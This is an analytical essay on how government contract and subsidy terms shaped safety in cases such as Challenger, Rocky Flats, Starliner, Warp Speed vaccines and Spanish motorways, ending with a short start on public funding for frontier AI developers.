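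Its designer, William Francis Gibbs, was determined to prevent a fire like the one that had killed more than 130 people on the liner Morro Castle in 1934. He allowed almost no wood on board apart from the pianos and the butchers' blocks. Furniture, fittings and even coat hangers were made of metal or other materials that did not burn easily. The hull had many watertight compartments, and the machinery was split between two engine rooms so that one hit would not stop the ship. An aluminium superstructure saved weight, which improved speed and stability.

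Both governments wanted ships for war, but only the Lusitania's protection against attack became a hazard to its passengers. The subsidy terms partly explain this difference. Cunard's annual payment depended on the ship reaching a set speed, whereas the American government shared the cost of a complete design. Gibbs could therefore use fireproof panels without losing a speed bonus, even if they were heavier or more expensive than wooden ones. He also cared more about fire safety than most designers did.

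The SS United States had no major fire in 17 years of service, but no torpedo hit it, so its compartments were never tested as the Lusitania's were. Its fireproofing also relied heavily on asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease in people who inhale the fibres. The specification dealt with fire, a danger widely understood at the time, but left workers exposed to asbestos, which received far less attention.

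### When a formula can include safety

A formula is most likely to distort a design when the designer can raise the rewarded number by giving up something that nobody checks before payment. Steep steps in the payment make this worse, because a small gain in the number can be worth more than a large loss in safety. Distortion matters less if customers or regulators can see the problem and the designer can correct it cheaply. These conditions applied more to Chinese batteries, which manufacturers could replace in the next model, than to the Lusitania's bulkheads.

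Unlike a mail service, a design can be tested for safety before the funder pays anything. A funder may wait decades to learn whether a railway is safe, but it can burn a wall panel, overheat a battery or calculate how far a flooded ship will lean. But the test has to cover the failure that matters. The Lusitania's bunkers made sense if the aim was to confine the water from a torpedo, but they might well have failed a test of whether the crew could still launch the boats. According to a technical paper reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, such a test should check whether the bunker doors would be closed when the damage occurred and whether water could cross freely to the other side of the ship.

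The effect of a safety test also depends on how failing it changes the payment. Suppose China had added a safety multiplier of 0.9 in 2018 for batteries that failed a fire test. A manufacturer could have used a denser battery that failed the test, earned the 1.1 multiplier for energy density and still received 99 per cent of the basic rate. If failing the test had meant no subsidy at all, as it did for ternary buses from 2017, extra energy density could not have made up for it.

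## What did contract fees reward in the Shuttle and nuclear weapons programmes?

A contractor can still profit from cutting costs in dangerous ways if its contract's penalty for a fatal accident is small enough. Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's solid rocket motors, stood to lose $10 million in fees if one of them destroyed a shuttle. On 28 January 1986, burning gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's solid rocket motors soon after launch. The shuttle broke apart, and its crew of seven died.

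### Thiokol's booster contract

Each motor consisted of four large segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints between the segments, but the design was unreliable, especially in cold weather.

From July 1983, NASA reimbursed Thiokol's costs and paid it an incentive fee. *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, sets out the formula. Thiokol kept 60 per cent of any saving below the target cost, up to a maximum total fee of 15 per cent of the contract's cost. Its fee also rose by 12.5 per cent if all the motors worked.

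If Thiokol had saved $1 million by skipping a test, it would have kept $600,000. Considering only the $10 million penalty, skipping the test would have paid off unless it raised the chance of losing a shuttle by more than 6 percentage points. Few shortcuts are that dangerous, so the company's reputation and future orders gave it much better reasons to be careful than the penalty did.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) describes two fees in the Shuttle Processing Contract, under which Lockheed prepared the shuttles for launch. The incentive fee could reach 14 per cent of the contract's value, while the award fee, which covered Lockheed's safety record among other things, could reach only 1 per cent. Safety affected both fees, because the incentive fee also depended on launching and recovering the shuttle safely. Accounts of Challenger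 often wrongly apply these figures to Thiokol, saying it could earn 14 per cent for cost and schedule but only 1 per cent for safety.

The size of Thiokol's bonus is also uncertain. The House committee wrote that the company was eligible for an incentive fee of probably about $75 million. The committee's lawyer said in an Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *NASA Awarded Thiokol Bonus of $75 Million*, that Thiokol had received $34.1 million since the accident and was still owed about $41 million. GAO later examined the contract files and put the production contract's total fee for work before the accident at $47.8 million. The $75 million may have been an estimate for the completed contract, which had a maximum fee of $84.4 million.

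Most of the $47.8 million was basic profit. Only $9.3 million came from incentives, with $6.9 million for keeping costs down and $2.4 million for the successful flights of the first seven sets of motors. A NASA official concluded that Thiokol had overstated its expected costs by about $2.2 million when it negotiated the price, which made it easier to come in below the target, so part of the cost saving was not real.

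The formula therefore favoured saving money, but there is little evidence that it kept Thiokol from fixing the joint. Before the accident, NASA was already reimbursing the company for redesigning the joint and paying it a fee for the work. The flawed design also predated the incentive fee. Leaks past the O-rings became more frequent after 1983, but both Thiokol's contract and the Shuttle's flight schedule changed in those years.

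The award fee in Thiokol's contract from 1980 to 1983 had done no better. NASA consistently rated the company "Excellent-Plus" or "Superior" in those years, although engineers had known about problems with the joints for years. NASA's managers did not understand how serious the fault was, so they could not have reflected it in the fee.

### The pressure to launch

NASA wanted the Shuttle to fly up to 24 times a year, mainly to reduce the cost per flight. The House committee concluded that this goal had created pressure throughout the agency and contributed directly to unsafe launches. It accepted that Congress and the White House shared the blame, because they had expected the Shuttle to provide reliable launches at competitive prices.

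Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the seals in August 1985. It recommended faster work on a solution but said the Shuttle could safely keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. Nobody at the meeting proposed grounding the fleet. NASA kept flying the Shuttle while it followed a 27-month plan to correct the fault. Larry Mulloy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, later testified that the agency had found a design deficiency, left it in place and gradually convinced itself that the risk was acceptable.

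The committee said the fundamental problem was poor technical decisions made over several years. It disagreed with the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, which had put more weight on a flawed decision-making process. But the committee also found that schedules and cost had taken priority over flight safety, and it criticised NASA's contracts for rewarding safety and quality too little. These explanations are compatible, since a manager under pressure to launch has a reason to accept a weak argument that launching is safe.

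The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers tried to postpone it because of the cold. According to the committee, the first reaction of Marshall's managers led Thiokol's management to discount the engineers' concerns. The company then recommended launching.

Thiokol had more at stake that night than its current fee. It was negotiating another production contract with NASA, which had just announced a plan to find a second supplier. GAO noted that if the two sides had gone to court over the accident, Thiokol might have argued that NASA had used economic pressure to obtain the company's recommendation. GAO's *Follow-up Evaluation of NASA's Solid Rocket Motor Procurement* (1989) shows how large the orders could be, describing a plan to buy 142 more motors from Thiokol for about $2.3 billion. No one has shown that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to protect this business, but the next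 contract could have influenced them much more than the fee formula.

Lockheed's work on the Shuttle shows the effects of the schedule more directly. In the months before the Challenger accident, some of its essential staff worked for weeks without a day off, often in 11- or 12-hour shifts. Their fatigue contributed to an incident that threatened the flight just before Challenger's. Workers also took parts from one shuttle to use in another because NASA had not supplied enough spares. The launch schedule and the shortage of parts explain the overtime better than the cost incentive in Lockheed's contract does, since overtime is expensive.

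### How NASA changed Thiokol's fees

After the accident, NASA considered making Thiokol replace the destroyed hardware, possibly including the shuttle itself. It negotiated instead because it was unsure of winning in court and feared a long case would harm the space programme. Thiokol had been NASA's only supplier of these motors since 1973.

Under the settlement, Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee, the same amount as in the penalty clause. In return, NASA agreed not to reach a formal conclusion about the company's responsibility. NASA also paid $505 million for the redesign and recovery work, but gave Thiokol no profit on it. At the 6.2 per cent profit the company earned on other work at the time, it would have made about $31 million, three times the fee reduction.

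The restructured contract, signed in May 1988, raised Thiokol's maximum fee from $84.4 million to $86 million. But the expected cost of the work had more than doubled, so the maximum fee fell from about 14 per cent of cost to 6 per cent.

NASA also replaced the cost formula with an award fee for the remaining work. Thiokol would receive a base fee of $11.3 million and could earn up to $26.4 million more. Half of the $26.4 million depended on the quality and timeliness of specific steps, such as a design review or the delivery of a set of motors. The other half depended on broader areas, including cost control, quality assurance and reliability. If Thiokol earned less than the full amount in one period, NASA could offer half of the shortfall again later. According to the GAO report, the official in charge of the contract wanted to be able to change what NASA rewarded as new weaknesses appeared.

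Quality improved, and a NASA audit in March 1988 praised Thiokol's quality assurance. But the company had also reorganised its quality assurance work, and both Thiokol and the Air Force office monitoring the plant had greatly increased the number of inspectors and inspections. The audit came two months before the parties signed the new contract, although they had agreed in principle on an award fee in 1987. The fee may have helped, but the extra inspections probably account for much of the improvement.

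Safety inside the factory improved less. GAO reports that NASA and the Air Force imposed financial penalties over recurring hazards but kept finding more hazards in their inspections. In December 1987, there was an explosion while Thiokol was building motors for Peacekeeper missiles. The Air Force concluded that the company's slow response to an earlier near accident may have contributed to it. NASA had not analysed the reported incidents to find their underlying causes, so it may not have known which improvements to reward.

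### The Shuttle operations contract

NASA gave safety a larger role in its next major Shuttle contract, the Space Flight Operations Contract, which began in October 1996. United Space Alliance, a joint venture later owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin, took over most of the work of preparing and operating the shuttles. NASA had previously divided this work among many companies.

The Congressional Budget Office (2003) described the fees a few months after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, when they amounted to about 9 per cent of the contract's cost. NASA's stated priorities were safe flight first, then launching on schedule, keeping the shuttles usable for their expected lifetime and improving the system. The company could earn no fee for reducing costs unless it exceeded expectations for safety. If NASA found it responsible for losing a shuttle or a life between final launch preparations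 and the shuttle's return, the company would lose all its fees for that six-month period.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also reported in 2003 that the company had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees, and that it kept 35 per cent of any cost savings.

These terms discouraged dangerous savings much more strongly than Thiokol's had. The contract was worth about $12.8 billion over eight years, so six months of fees came to roughly $70 million. A $1 million saving would have earned the company $350,000. That saving would have been unprofitable if it added more than half a percentage point to the chance of a loss for which NASA held the company responsible, compared with 6 points under Thiokol's contract.

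Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. United Space Alliance attached the tank to the shuttle, but NASA bought the tank from another company under a separate contract, so the operations contract's fees cannot explain why the foam came off. The fees could have influenced United Space Alliance staff who helped assess the damage during the flight, but NASA's managers decided how to respond.

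The Columbia board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. It criticised tight budgets, pressure to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station, and managers who had come to see lost foam as a maintenance problem. It also found that job cuts and outsourcing had removed much of the experience NASA needed to oversee safety. In the board's account, this loss of expertise matters more than the details of the fees.

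Much of that loss happened before the new contract. NASA had 4,000 employees working on the Shuttle in 1992, 2,650 in 1996 and 1,724 in 2002. It also reduced its own mandatory inspections for each launch from about 44,000 before 1989 to 22,000 by the mid-1990s, and then to about 8,500 in 1997 and 1998. The contractor still checked some of the work that NASA stopped inspecting in the last reduction. For example, both had inspected the heat-resistant tiles after each flight, and the contractor continued to do so. NASA restored a few inspections after it found wiring problems on Columbia in 1999.

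NASA was doing fewer inspections of its own, so it depended more on the contractor's records to judge whether the work was safe. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Report on Audit of Space Shuttle Program Management Safety Observations* (2001) recommended making sure that the agency's tracking system accurately reflected the contractor's accidents and close calls. If officials used incomplete records to set the fee, the contractor could have met the safety conditions while being less safe than it appeared.

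In a later audit, in March 2004, the same office tried to establish whether the fees encouraged safe Shuttle operations, but it could not reach a conclusion (NASA Office of Inspector General, *Semiannual Report*, 2004). It observed that NASA had changed the weights it gave to operational safety and quality, and the way it told the company what it would reward. A senior NASA official then asked for a plan to communicate the criteria consistently.

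Shifting the weights can be useful. For example, if NASA saw more mistakes in the workshop, it could increase the reward for quality. But the company needs enough notice to respond to a change, and frequent changes make it harder to tell whether a fee has worked. The audit is therefore evidence that the fee was poorly managed, but it doesn't show that the fee was dangerous.

A 2007 GAO review, summarised in Government Executive's *Payouts to NASA contractors questioned* (2007), found that NASA's award fees averaged 90 per cent of the maximum and that officials had not tied them to results. Some companies received high fees despite missing their cost and schedule targets. A contractor that expects 90 per cent almost regardless of the outcome has little to gain from doing better.

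### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it for the Energy Department from 1975 to the end of 1989. The department reimbursed Rockwell's costs and paid it an award fee.

The department needed the cores, set the fee and largely regulated nuclear safety at its own plants. A drop in production was obvious at once, but waste could leak into the soil unnoticed for years. Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to see what was happening.

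In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. GAO reported that October that the award fees had not adequately reflected the plant's environmental, safety and health problems. In 1992, Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous-waste and water-pollution laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The fine was a record for a hazardous-waste case, but less than the company had earned in fees for running the plant.

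Prosecutors could not substantiate the most dramatic allegation behind the raid, that workers had secretly burned waste in an incinerator that was supposed to be closed. Rockwell argued that it could not do the work the department wanted without breaking the law, because the waste had nowhere else to go. If so, changing the fee would not have been enough, and the department would also have had to provide storage or accept lower production.

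The chemical company DuPont built the Savannah River plant in South Carolina and ran it until 1989 for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so it had no award fee to protect. Yet in 1988, Congress learned of about thirty serious reactor incidents there that the public had not known about, some of them decades old. Secrecy and the priority given to production could evidently cause problems even without a profit incentive.

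The fees at Rocky Flats probably still did some harm. High payments showed Rockwell's managers that the department was satisfied, and gave the company no financial reason to slow production and deal with the waste. The department later made fees conditional on safety, but the main failure was in how officials used the fee, since they could have reduced Rockwell's award in the 1980s under the existing contract.

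### Starliner and Crew Dragon

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA stopped owning the spacecraft that carried its astronauts to the space station. Its Commercial Crew Program pays companies to develop and operate their own spacecraft. In 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon. NASA pays both companies as they reach milestones.

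A fixed price gives a company a stronger reason to save money than the Shuttle contracts did, because the company keeps every dollar it saves. Thiokol kept 60 cents of each dollar it saved, and United Space Alliance kept 35 cents. A company with a fixed price also pays for its own mistakes. Boeing's extra costs on Starliner, for example, had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A shortcut could therefore cost Boeing far more than it saved if it led to another test flight.

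Starliner made uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022, then carried two astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the space station, failures in its propulsion system left it without full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers recovered control, and Starliner docked. NASA later decided Starliner was not safe enough to bring the astronauts home, so the capsule returned empty in September. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that it suffered another propulsion failure on the way back, though it landed successfully. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for about ten days, came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

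NASA released its investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, described a "complex interplay" of hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership mistakes and cultural problems. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said the spacecraft had design and engineering deficiencies but that the agency's decisions and leadership were more troubling.

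Isaacman attributed part of the failure to the form of the contract. He said NASA's "limited-touch" approach to buying and managing Starliner had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify a spacecraft for human flight. NASA owned the vehicles under the Shuttle contracts and could inspect the work as it chose, but it had fewer rights to the companies' data under Commercial Crew.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which summarises a June 2026 audit, says that NASA never used its limited right to data from Boeing's flight simulator and so did not fully analyse failures in the simulations. NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space, and had accepted unrealistic schedules.

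NASA also wanted two companies so that it could keep flying if one had to stop. This aim was sensible, but it gave officials a reason to overlook Boeing's problems. Isaacman said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds". The agency took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, which he blamed on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando, 2026). NASA's managers had once faced similar pressure to launch the Shuttle, although the contracts were very different.

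SpaceX worked under the same type of contract for $1.6 billion less. NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, and by June 2026 it had completed 12 crewed missions under the programme. SpaceX also had early technical problems, including a capsule that exploded in a 2019 ground test, but it resolved them before carrying astronauts.

SpaceX's record shows that a company can build a safe spacecraft under fixed prices and milestone payments. These terms may still have made Boeing's problems worse, since a company losing money on a contract has a reason to limit further testing. Two companies are too few for a reliable comparison. SpaceX had also already flown an earlier version of its capsule with cargo, and NASA's confidence in Boeing may have led it to supervise the two companies differently.

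NASA's payments to Boeing were less fixed than the contract's name suggests. In 2019, auditors questioned money that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing to speed up the work. The questioned sum was $187 million according to one NASA Office of Inspector General summary, and $43 million according to the 2026 summary. In 2026, auditors questioned another $127.9 million because NASA had authorised further Starliner flights before it was certain they would take place. NASA also paid SpaceX $17 million to bring forward flights that it had planned for Starliner.

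When a company receives money for future flights before its spacecraft is certified, it has less to lose if certification takes longer. The auditors therefore recommended that NASA withhold payments for Starliner-3, Boeing's third planned operational flight, until it certifies the spacecraft, as far as the contract allows. Space.com's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that NASA agreed. At the time of the audit, NASA did not expect certification before 2027 and had decided that Starliner's next flight would carry only cargo.

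## Which contract terms have kept safety from giving way?

The auditors recommended requiring safety approval before payment on Starliner-3, a condition the US government had used when buying a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. The US Energy Department cuts contractors' fees after safety failures, and Spain has paid some motorway companies more when their roads had better safety records.

### Vaccines bought before approval

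A drug company normally waits for trial results before it makes a vaccine on a large scale, because doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defense departments launched in May 2020, paid companies to start manufacturing before the results were in. By January 2021, five of its six vaccines were in large-scale manufacture, although three of those five were still in their final trials, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The programme saved time by manufacturing vaccines during the trials rather than by testing less. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose money but no patient would receive the doses.

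GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that the awards from March to November 2020 totaled $12.8 billion and covered development work and the first 600 million doses. By March 2021, the government had committed at least $20 billion.

Pfizer had the strictest terms. The government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but would pay only as doses arrived and after the FDA, the American drug regulator, had authorised or licensed the vaccine. If Pfizer had dropped the vaccine because of new safety data, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost. The other five companies received money as they reached production milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorised their vaccines. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, could claim the full price of finished doses even if the FDA later revoked its authorisation.

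Pfizer therefore stood to lose far more than the others if it stopped. Yet the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, so neither form of payment clearly led to faster authorisation. The FDA decided whether anyone could use any of the six companies' vaccines.

Moderna would also earn a speed bonus of $3 a dose, on top of $12.25, if the FDA authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021. On 100 million doses, the bonus was worth $300 million. Moderna could not earn it by cutting the trial short, because the FDA required clear evidence of safety and effectiveness from at least one large trial. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 participants, and Pfizer's and Janssen's had about 44,000 each. A bonus like this could be dangerous if the company decided when its own product was ready.

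The FDA was not fully independent of the funder, because it is part of the health department that helped to run Warp Speed. In autumn 2020, it wanted to issue guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for authorisation. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The guidance would have made authorisation before the November presidential election almost impossible, and the White House held it up. On 6 October, the FDA published the two-month standard in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the guidance.

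Waiting was harmful, because COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans a week. But Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November, only eleven days after announcing its first results. The standard held partly because the FDA's process was public and involved outside experts, which made the agency hard to overrule quietly.

Even large trials could not detect very rare harm. In April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a severe type of blood clot among some 6.8 million recipients. At that rate, there was about a 2 per cent chance that any of the roughly 22,000 people vaccinated in Janssen's trial would have had such a clot. A longer trial would have helped little, so safety also depended on monitoring after release and on officials willing to halt vaccinations.

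Drug law already required FDA approval for any vaccine, so the contracts did not create this safeguard. American law also protected the companies from most lawsuits over COVID-19 vaccines, which removed one of the usual financial reasons to be careful. The contracts' main achievement was to pay for speed while leaving the approval decision to the FDA.

### A factory paid to stand ready

In May 2020, the health department awarded Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company, a $628 million contract to keep factory space ready for Warp Speed. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), about $542 million of the contract, as later amended, was for reserving capacity. Emergent received $27 million a month for this even if it made nothing. Its finance chief told investors that reserving the space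 cost the company very little.

The contract required Emergent to keep its plants ready to meet good manufacturing practices, the minimum standards for making drugs safely and consistently. But the health department began paying without first making Emergent show that it could meet them. Government inspectors had found failures in quality control and staff training at Emergent's Baltimore plant in April 2020, a month before the award. In June, the FDA told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production. The department still added a $30 million contract in July to reserve more space there.

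Emergent made vaccine ingredients for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at this plant. In March 2021, a Johnson & Johnson test found that one batch contained material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. The government halted production in April. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) attributes the contamination to poor cleaning, waste handling and training. Emergent told the FDA that a sudden move to full production of two vaccines had strained the plant.

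Testing caught the contaminated doses before anyone received them, but the waste was enormous:

| Doses lost | Reason |
|---|---|
| 240 million | Quality failures before the halt in April 2021 |
| 60 million | Expired while in quarantine |
| 90 million | Quality failures after production resumed in August 2021 |
| 135 million | Made after production resumed and rejected by August 2022 |

The total of 525 million comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). After tests showed they were safe, the FDA released another 180 million doses made before the halt.

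These documents come from Democratic politicians and their staff, who had a political interest in criticising a Trump administration contract. Their account of the plant is still credible because it draws on Emergent's emails and its customers' audits, and because regulators in Canada, South Africa and the European Union also found that the plant broke manufacturing rules.

The monthly fee probably did not cause the contamination, since the plant's problems were older than the contract, but it weakened Emergent's financial reason to fix them. If payment had depended on passing an inspection, each month of delay would have cost the company $27 million. That would also have given it a stronger reason to hide problems. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags marking two containers as possibly faulty. A consultant to Emergent believed they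 did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

Private customers' payments did not solve the problem either. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed or that Emergent abandoned. Johnson & Johnson's testing worked better, and the company had good reason to test because patients would receive the vaccine under its name.

The health department ended the contract in November 2021 after paying $330 million, which saved the remaining $320 million or so. It could have tried to terminate for default but settled to avoid a long court case, much as NASA had with Thiokol. It did not use a clawback, because some of the plant's doses were usable.

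### Cutting fees after safety failures

The Energy Department set out its current policy on cutting earned fees in *Acquisition Regulations; Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives* (2003), after decades of problems at Rocky Flats and other weapons plants. The policy covers both safety and security failures, and each cut applies to the fee for one period, usually a year.

The clause for companies that run the department's laboratories and plants, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), sorts failures by severity:

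| Degree | Safety failures covered | Cut in the period's fee |
|---|---|---|
| First | Those that caused, or could be expected to cause, serious injury or death to a worker | 26 to 100% |
| Second | Those that caused or nearly caused less serious harm, and some near misses | 11 to 26% |
| Third | Those that show a lack of attention to safety, such as leaving known faults uncorrected | Up to 11% |

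The Department of Energy's *Part 942* (2026) keeps the same percentages for its other contracts.

This design partly addresses the difficulty of tying payment to rare events, because the department can cut the fee for a dangerous practice before anyone dies. The contractor also has a reason to report problems, because officials must consider self-reporting when they set the cut, and failing to report an event can itself count as a third-degree failure.

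The cut cannot exceed the fee for the period, however much damage an accident causes. Under the department's rule on *Worker safety and health*, officials can also impose either a fee cut or a civil penalty for a worker-safety violation, but not both.

GAO examined 239 annual evaluations of the department's main contractors from fiscal years 2006 to 2016. It listed fee cuts made outside the normal evaluation for 19 of these, or about 8 per cent, and a few of the cuts had nothing to do with safety. Most were for less than $1 million and no more than 10 per cent of the fee the contractor had earned. The cuts total about $54 million, against total fees of $4.3 billion. One case, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, accounts for almost two-thirds of the $54 million.

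In 2014, a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed improperly burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository also in New Mexico. The plant did not resume waste disposal until 2017. The Los Alamos contractor lost its whole award fee and most of its fixed fee, and the plant's operator kept only 7 per cent of its available fee. Together they lost almost $65 million, about a tenth of what the accident was expected to cost taxpayers.

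The Los Alamos contractor lost much more than the immediate penalty when the department decided, partly because of the accident, to seek new bids for the laboratory. The contractor could have earned up to $500 million in fees over seven more years. As with the operator who was late and risked losing a twenty-year subsidy, the prospect of losing future business was a much stronger reason for care than the immediate penalty.

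Even so, the contractor lost another 27 per cent of its award fee in 2015, after an electrical accident and an incident involving highly enriched uranium. A new company took over in 2018. Leone's *NNSA Cites Frustrations With Kansas City, Los Alamos in 2019 Contractor Evaluations* reports that the new company missed nearly 45 per cent of its potential award fee for 2019 because of weak safety. Officials were evidently willing to impose large losses at Los Alamos, but the losses did not quickly make the laboratory safe.

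A separate fee cut for safety failures, if officials decide to use it, prevents good production figures from cancelling out a failure, as they can when safety is only one part of an overall score. After trespassers broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012, high ratings in other areas offset the contractor's low rating for operations, and it still received more than half of its award fee. Overall, the department's contractors received a median of 94 per cent of their available award and incentive fees.

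Officials also need to know about the failure. GAO's *DOE Contracting*, an August 2026 audit, reports that contractors partly oversee their own performance. *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* (Camden, 2026) reports that the auditors found no clear criteria for judging this oversight at the Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos cleanup sites. The small number of cuts could therefore mean that serious failures were rare, that officials were lenient or that nobody noticed them. GAO's figures cannot show how many accidents the clause prevented.

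### Paying for safer roads

Road accidents are common enough for a government to pay for safety directly. If a motorway averages 100 accidents a year, the number will usually vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so a fall to 70 would probably reflect a real improvement. Deaths are a less reliable measure, because a road that averages four a year could easily have one or seven.

Some of Spain's contracts with private motorway companies have paid the company more when its road had a better safety record (Rangel, Vassallo and Arenas, 2012, *Effectiveness of safety-based incentives in Public Private Partnerships*). The company can respond by improving signs, barriers and road surfaces, or by clearing obstacles faster.

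*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Safety-Based Incentives in Public Private Partnerships* (Rangel, Vasallo and Arenas, 2011) tests whether the payments worked using Poisson and negative binomial regressions. Both methods analyse counts of events, and the second allows for roads that differ more than chance would predict. Traffic volume and the share of heavy vehicles, which the companies could hardly control, strongly influenced safety, but the incentives were still associated with fewer accidents, injuries and deaths. On Spain's main road network from 2007 to 2009, toll motorways were also safer than conventionally funded roads under similar conditions, especially if their contracts rewarded safety.

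However, the government did not assign these contracts at random. If it put safety payments mainly into contracts for newer roads, better design could explain some of the difference. Albalate and Bel-Piñana found that design quality had the greatest influence on safety in the Spanish network. They also found that, among roads of similar quality, privately run ones still tended to be safer, but they called for more research to confirm this.

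The measure could also miss some accidents. If high tolls push drivers onto older roads nearby, the motorway may have fewer accidents while the region has more. A payment based on accidents per kilometre driven would at least stop the company from benefiting simply because it had less traffic.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside the earlier failures. "Stopping" means cancelling a trip, halting production or holding back a product.

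| Case | What the government paid for | Who checked safety | Who could stop | Who lost money by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Line | Regular mail voyages | The company; a naval constructor while the ships were being built | The company or captain | The company |
| Old 97 | A fast, punctual mail train | The railway | The railway or engineer | The railway |
| Air mail before the 1919 strike | Flights on schedule | Post Office managers and pilots | Managers; pilots at the risk of dismissal | The pilot |
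| China's car batteries | Range and energy density | Carmakers and regulators, outside the payment formula | Carmakers or regulators | The carmaker |
| Thiokol | Low costs and successful flights | Thiokol and NASA | NASA | Thiokol, if it lost future orders |
| Rocky Flats | Weapons production | The Energy Department and its contractor | Either of them | The contractor |
| Pfizer | Authorised vaccine doses | The FDA | The FDA or Pfizer | Pfizer |
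| The other five vaccine companies | Production milestones | The FDA | The FDA or the company | Mostly the government |
| Emergent | Reserved factory space | Emergent, its customers and the FDA | Any of them | At first, mostly the government |
| Energy Department contractors today | Running laboratories and plants | The contractor and the department | Either of them | The contractor, if it missed its targets |
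| Spanish motorways | Road service and a good safety record | Public authorities, from accident records | The authorities or the company | The company, through lost tolls |

Pfizer had as much reason to continue as any company in the table, so the prospect of a large financial loss from stopping does not always lead to unsafe decisions. The FDA could refuse the vaccine without bearing Pfizer's loss of revenue. NASA and the Energy Department, by contrast, had to judge the safety of work they needed finished.

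Other differences could explain the outcomes just as well. A trial can reveal many of a vaccine's dangers within months, but no similar test could have shown how a captain would behave in fog. The vaccine companies also had experienced staff and worldwide reputations to protect, and they worked more than a century after Collins.

These cases are also not a random sample. The earlier ones are well known because something went wrong, while Warp Speed and the Spanish roads were included because their safety terms seemed to work. Many mail contracts with penalties for lateness ended without a notable accident, and some contracts with strong safety terms must have failed. The table can help identify terms worth testing, but it cannot prove that any of them caused the results. A proper test would start with every contract of one type, such as all of Spain's motorway concessions, and compare accidents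 before and after the payment terms changed.

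## What public money do frontier AI developers receive, and for what?

South Korea's government gives AI developers free computing power if their models do well enough in a contest, and it plans to buy shares in a developer in 2027. The US government mainly pays to use models that companies have already built. Officials in both countries have published terms that reward capability or speed, but safety is a smaller and vaguer part of those terms.

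These arrangements put different amounts of pressure on a company. A developer that needs public money to train its next model has a strong reason to follow the funder's terms, while one with many other customers can more easily turn down a government contract.

| Programme | Form of support | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's foundation model contest | Subsidy: free use of computer chips | About 40 billion won per team for six months | Surviving each elimination round |
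| South Korea's frontier programme, from 2027 | Equity | 4.7 trillion won | Winning a tender and attracting private investment |
| South Korea's "AI for All" service | Procurement | 250 billion won proposed for 2027 | Running chatbots and AI agents for the public |
| The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts | Procurement | Up to $200 million per company | Delivering AI tools |

At about 1,350 won to the dollar, a team in the contest receives roughly $30 million in support every six months, and the frontier programme is worth about $3.5 billion.

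South Korea also has a much broader Public Growth Fund, which will invest 150 trillion won of state and private money over five years in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. According to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026), the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms by the end of November 2026. Many of these firms do not train frontier models, so most of this money may have gone to companies other than frontier developers.

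### South Korea's foundation model contest

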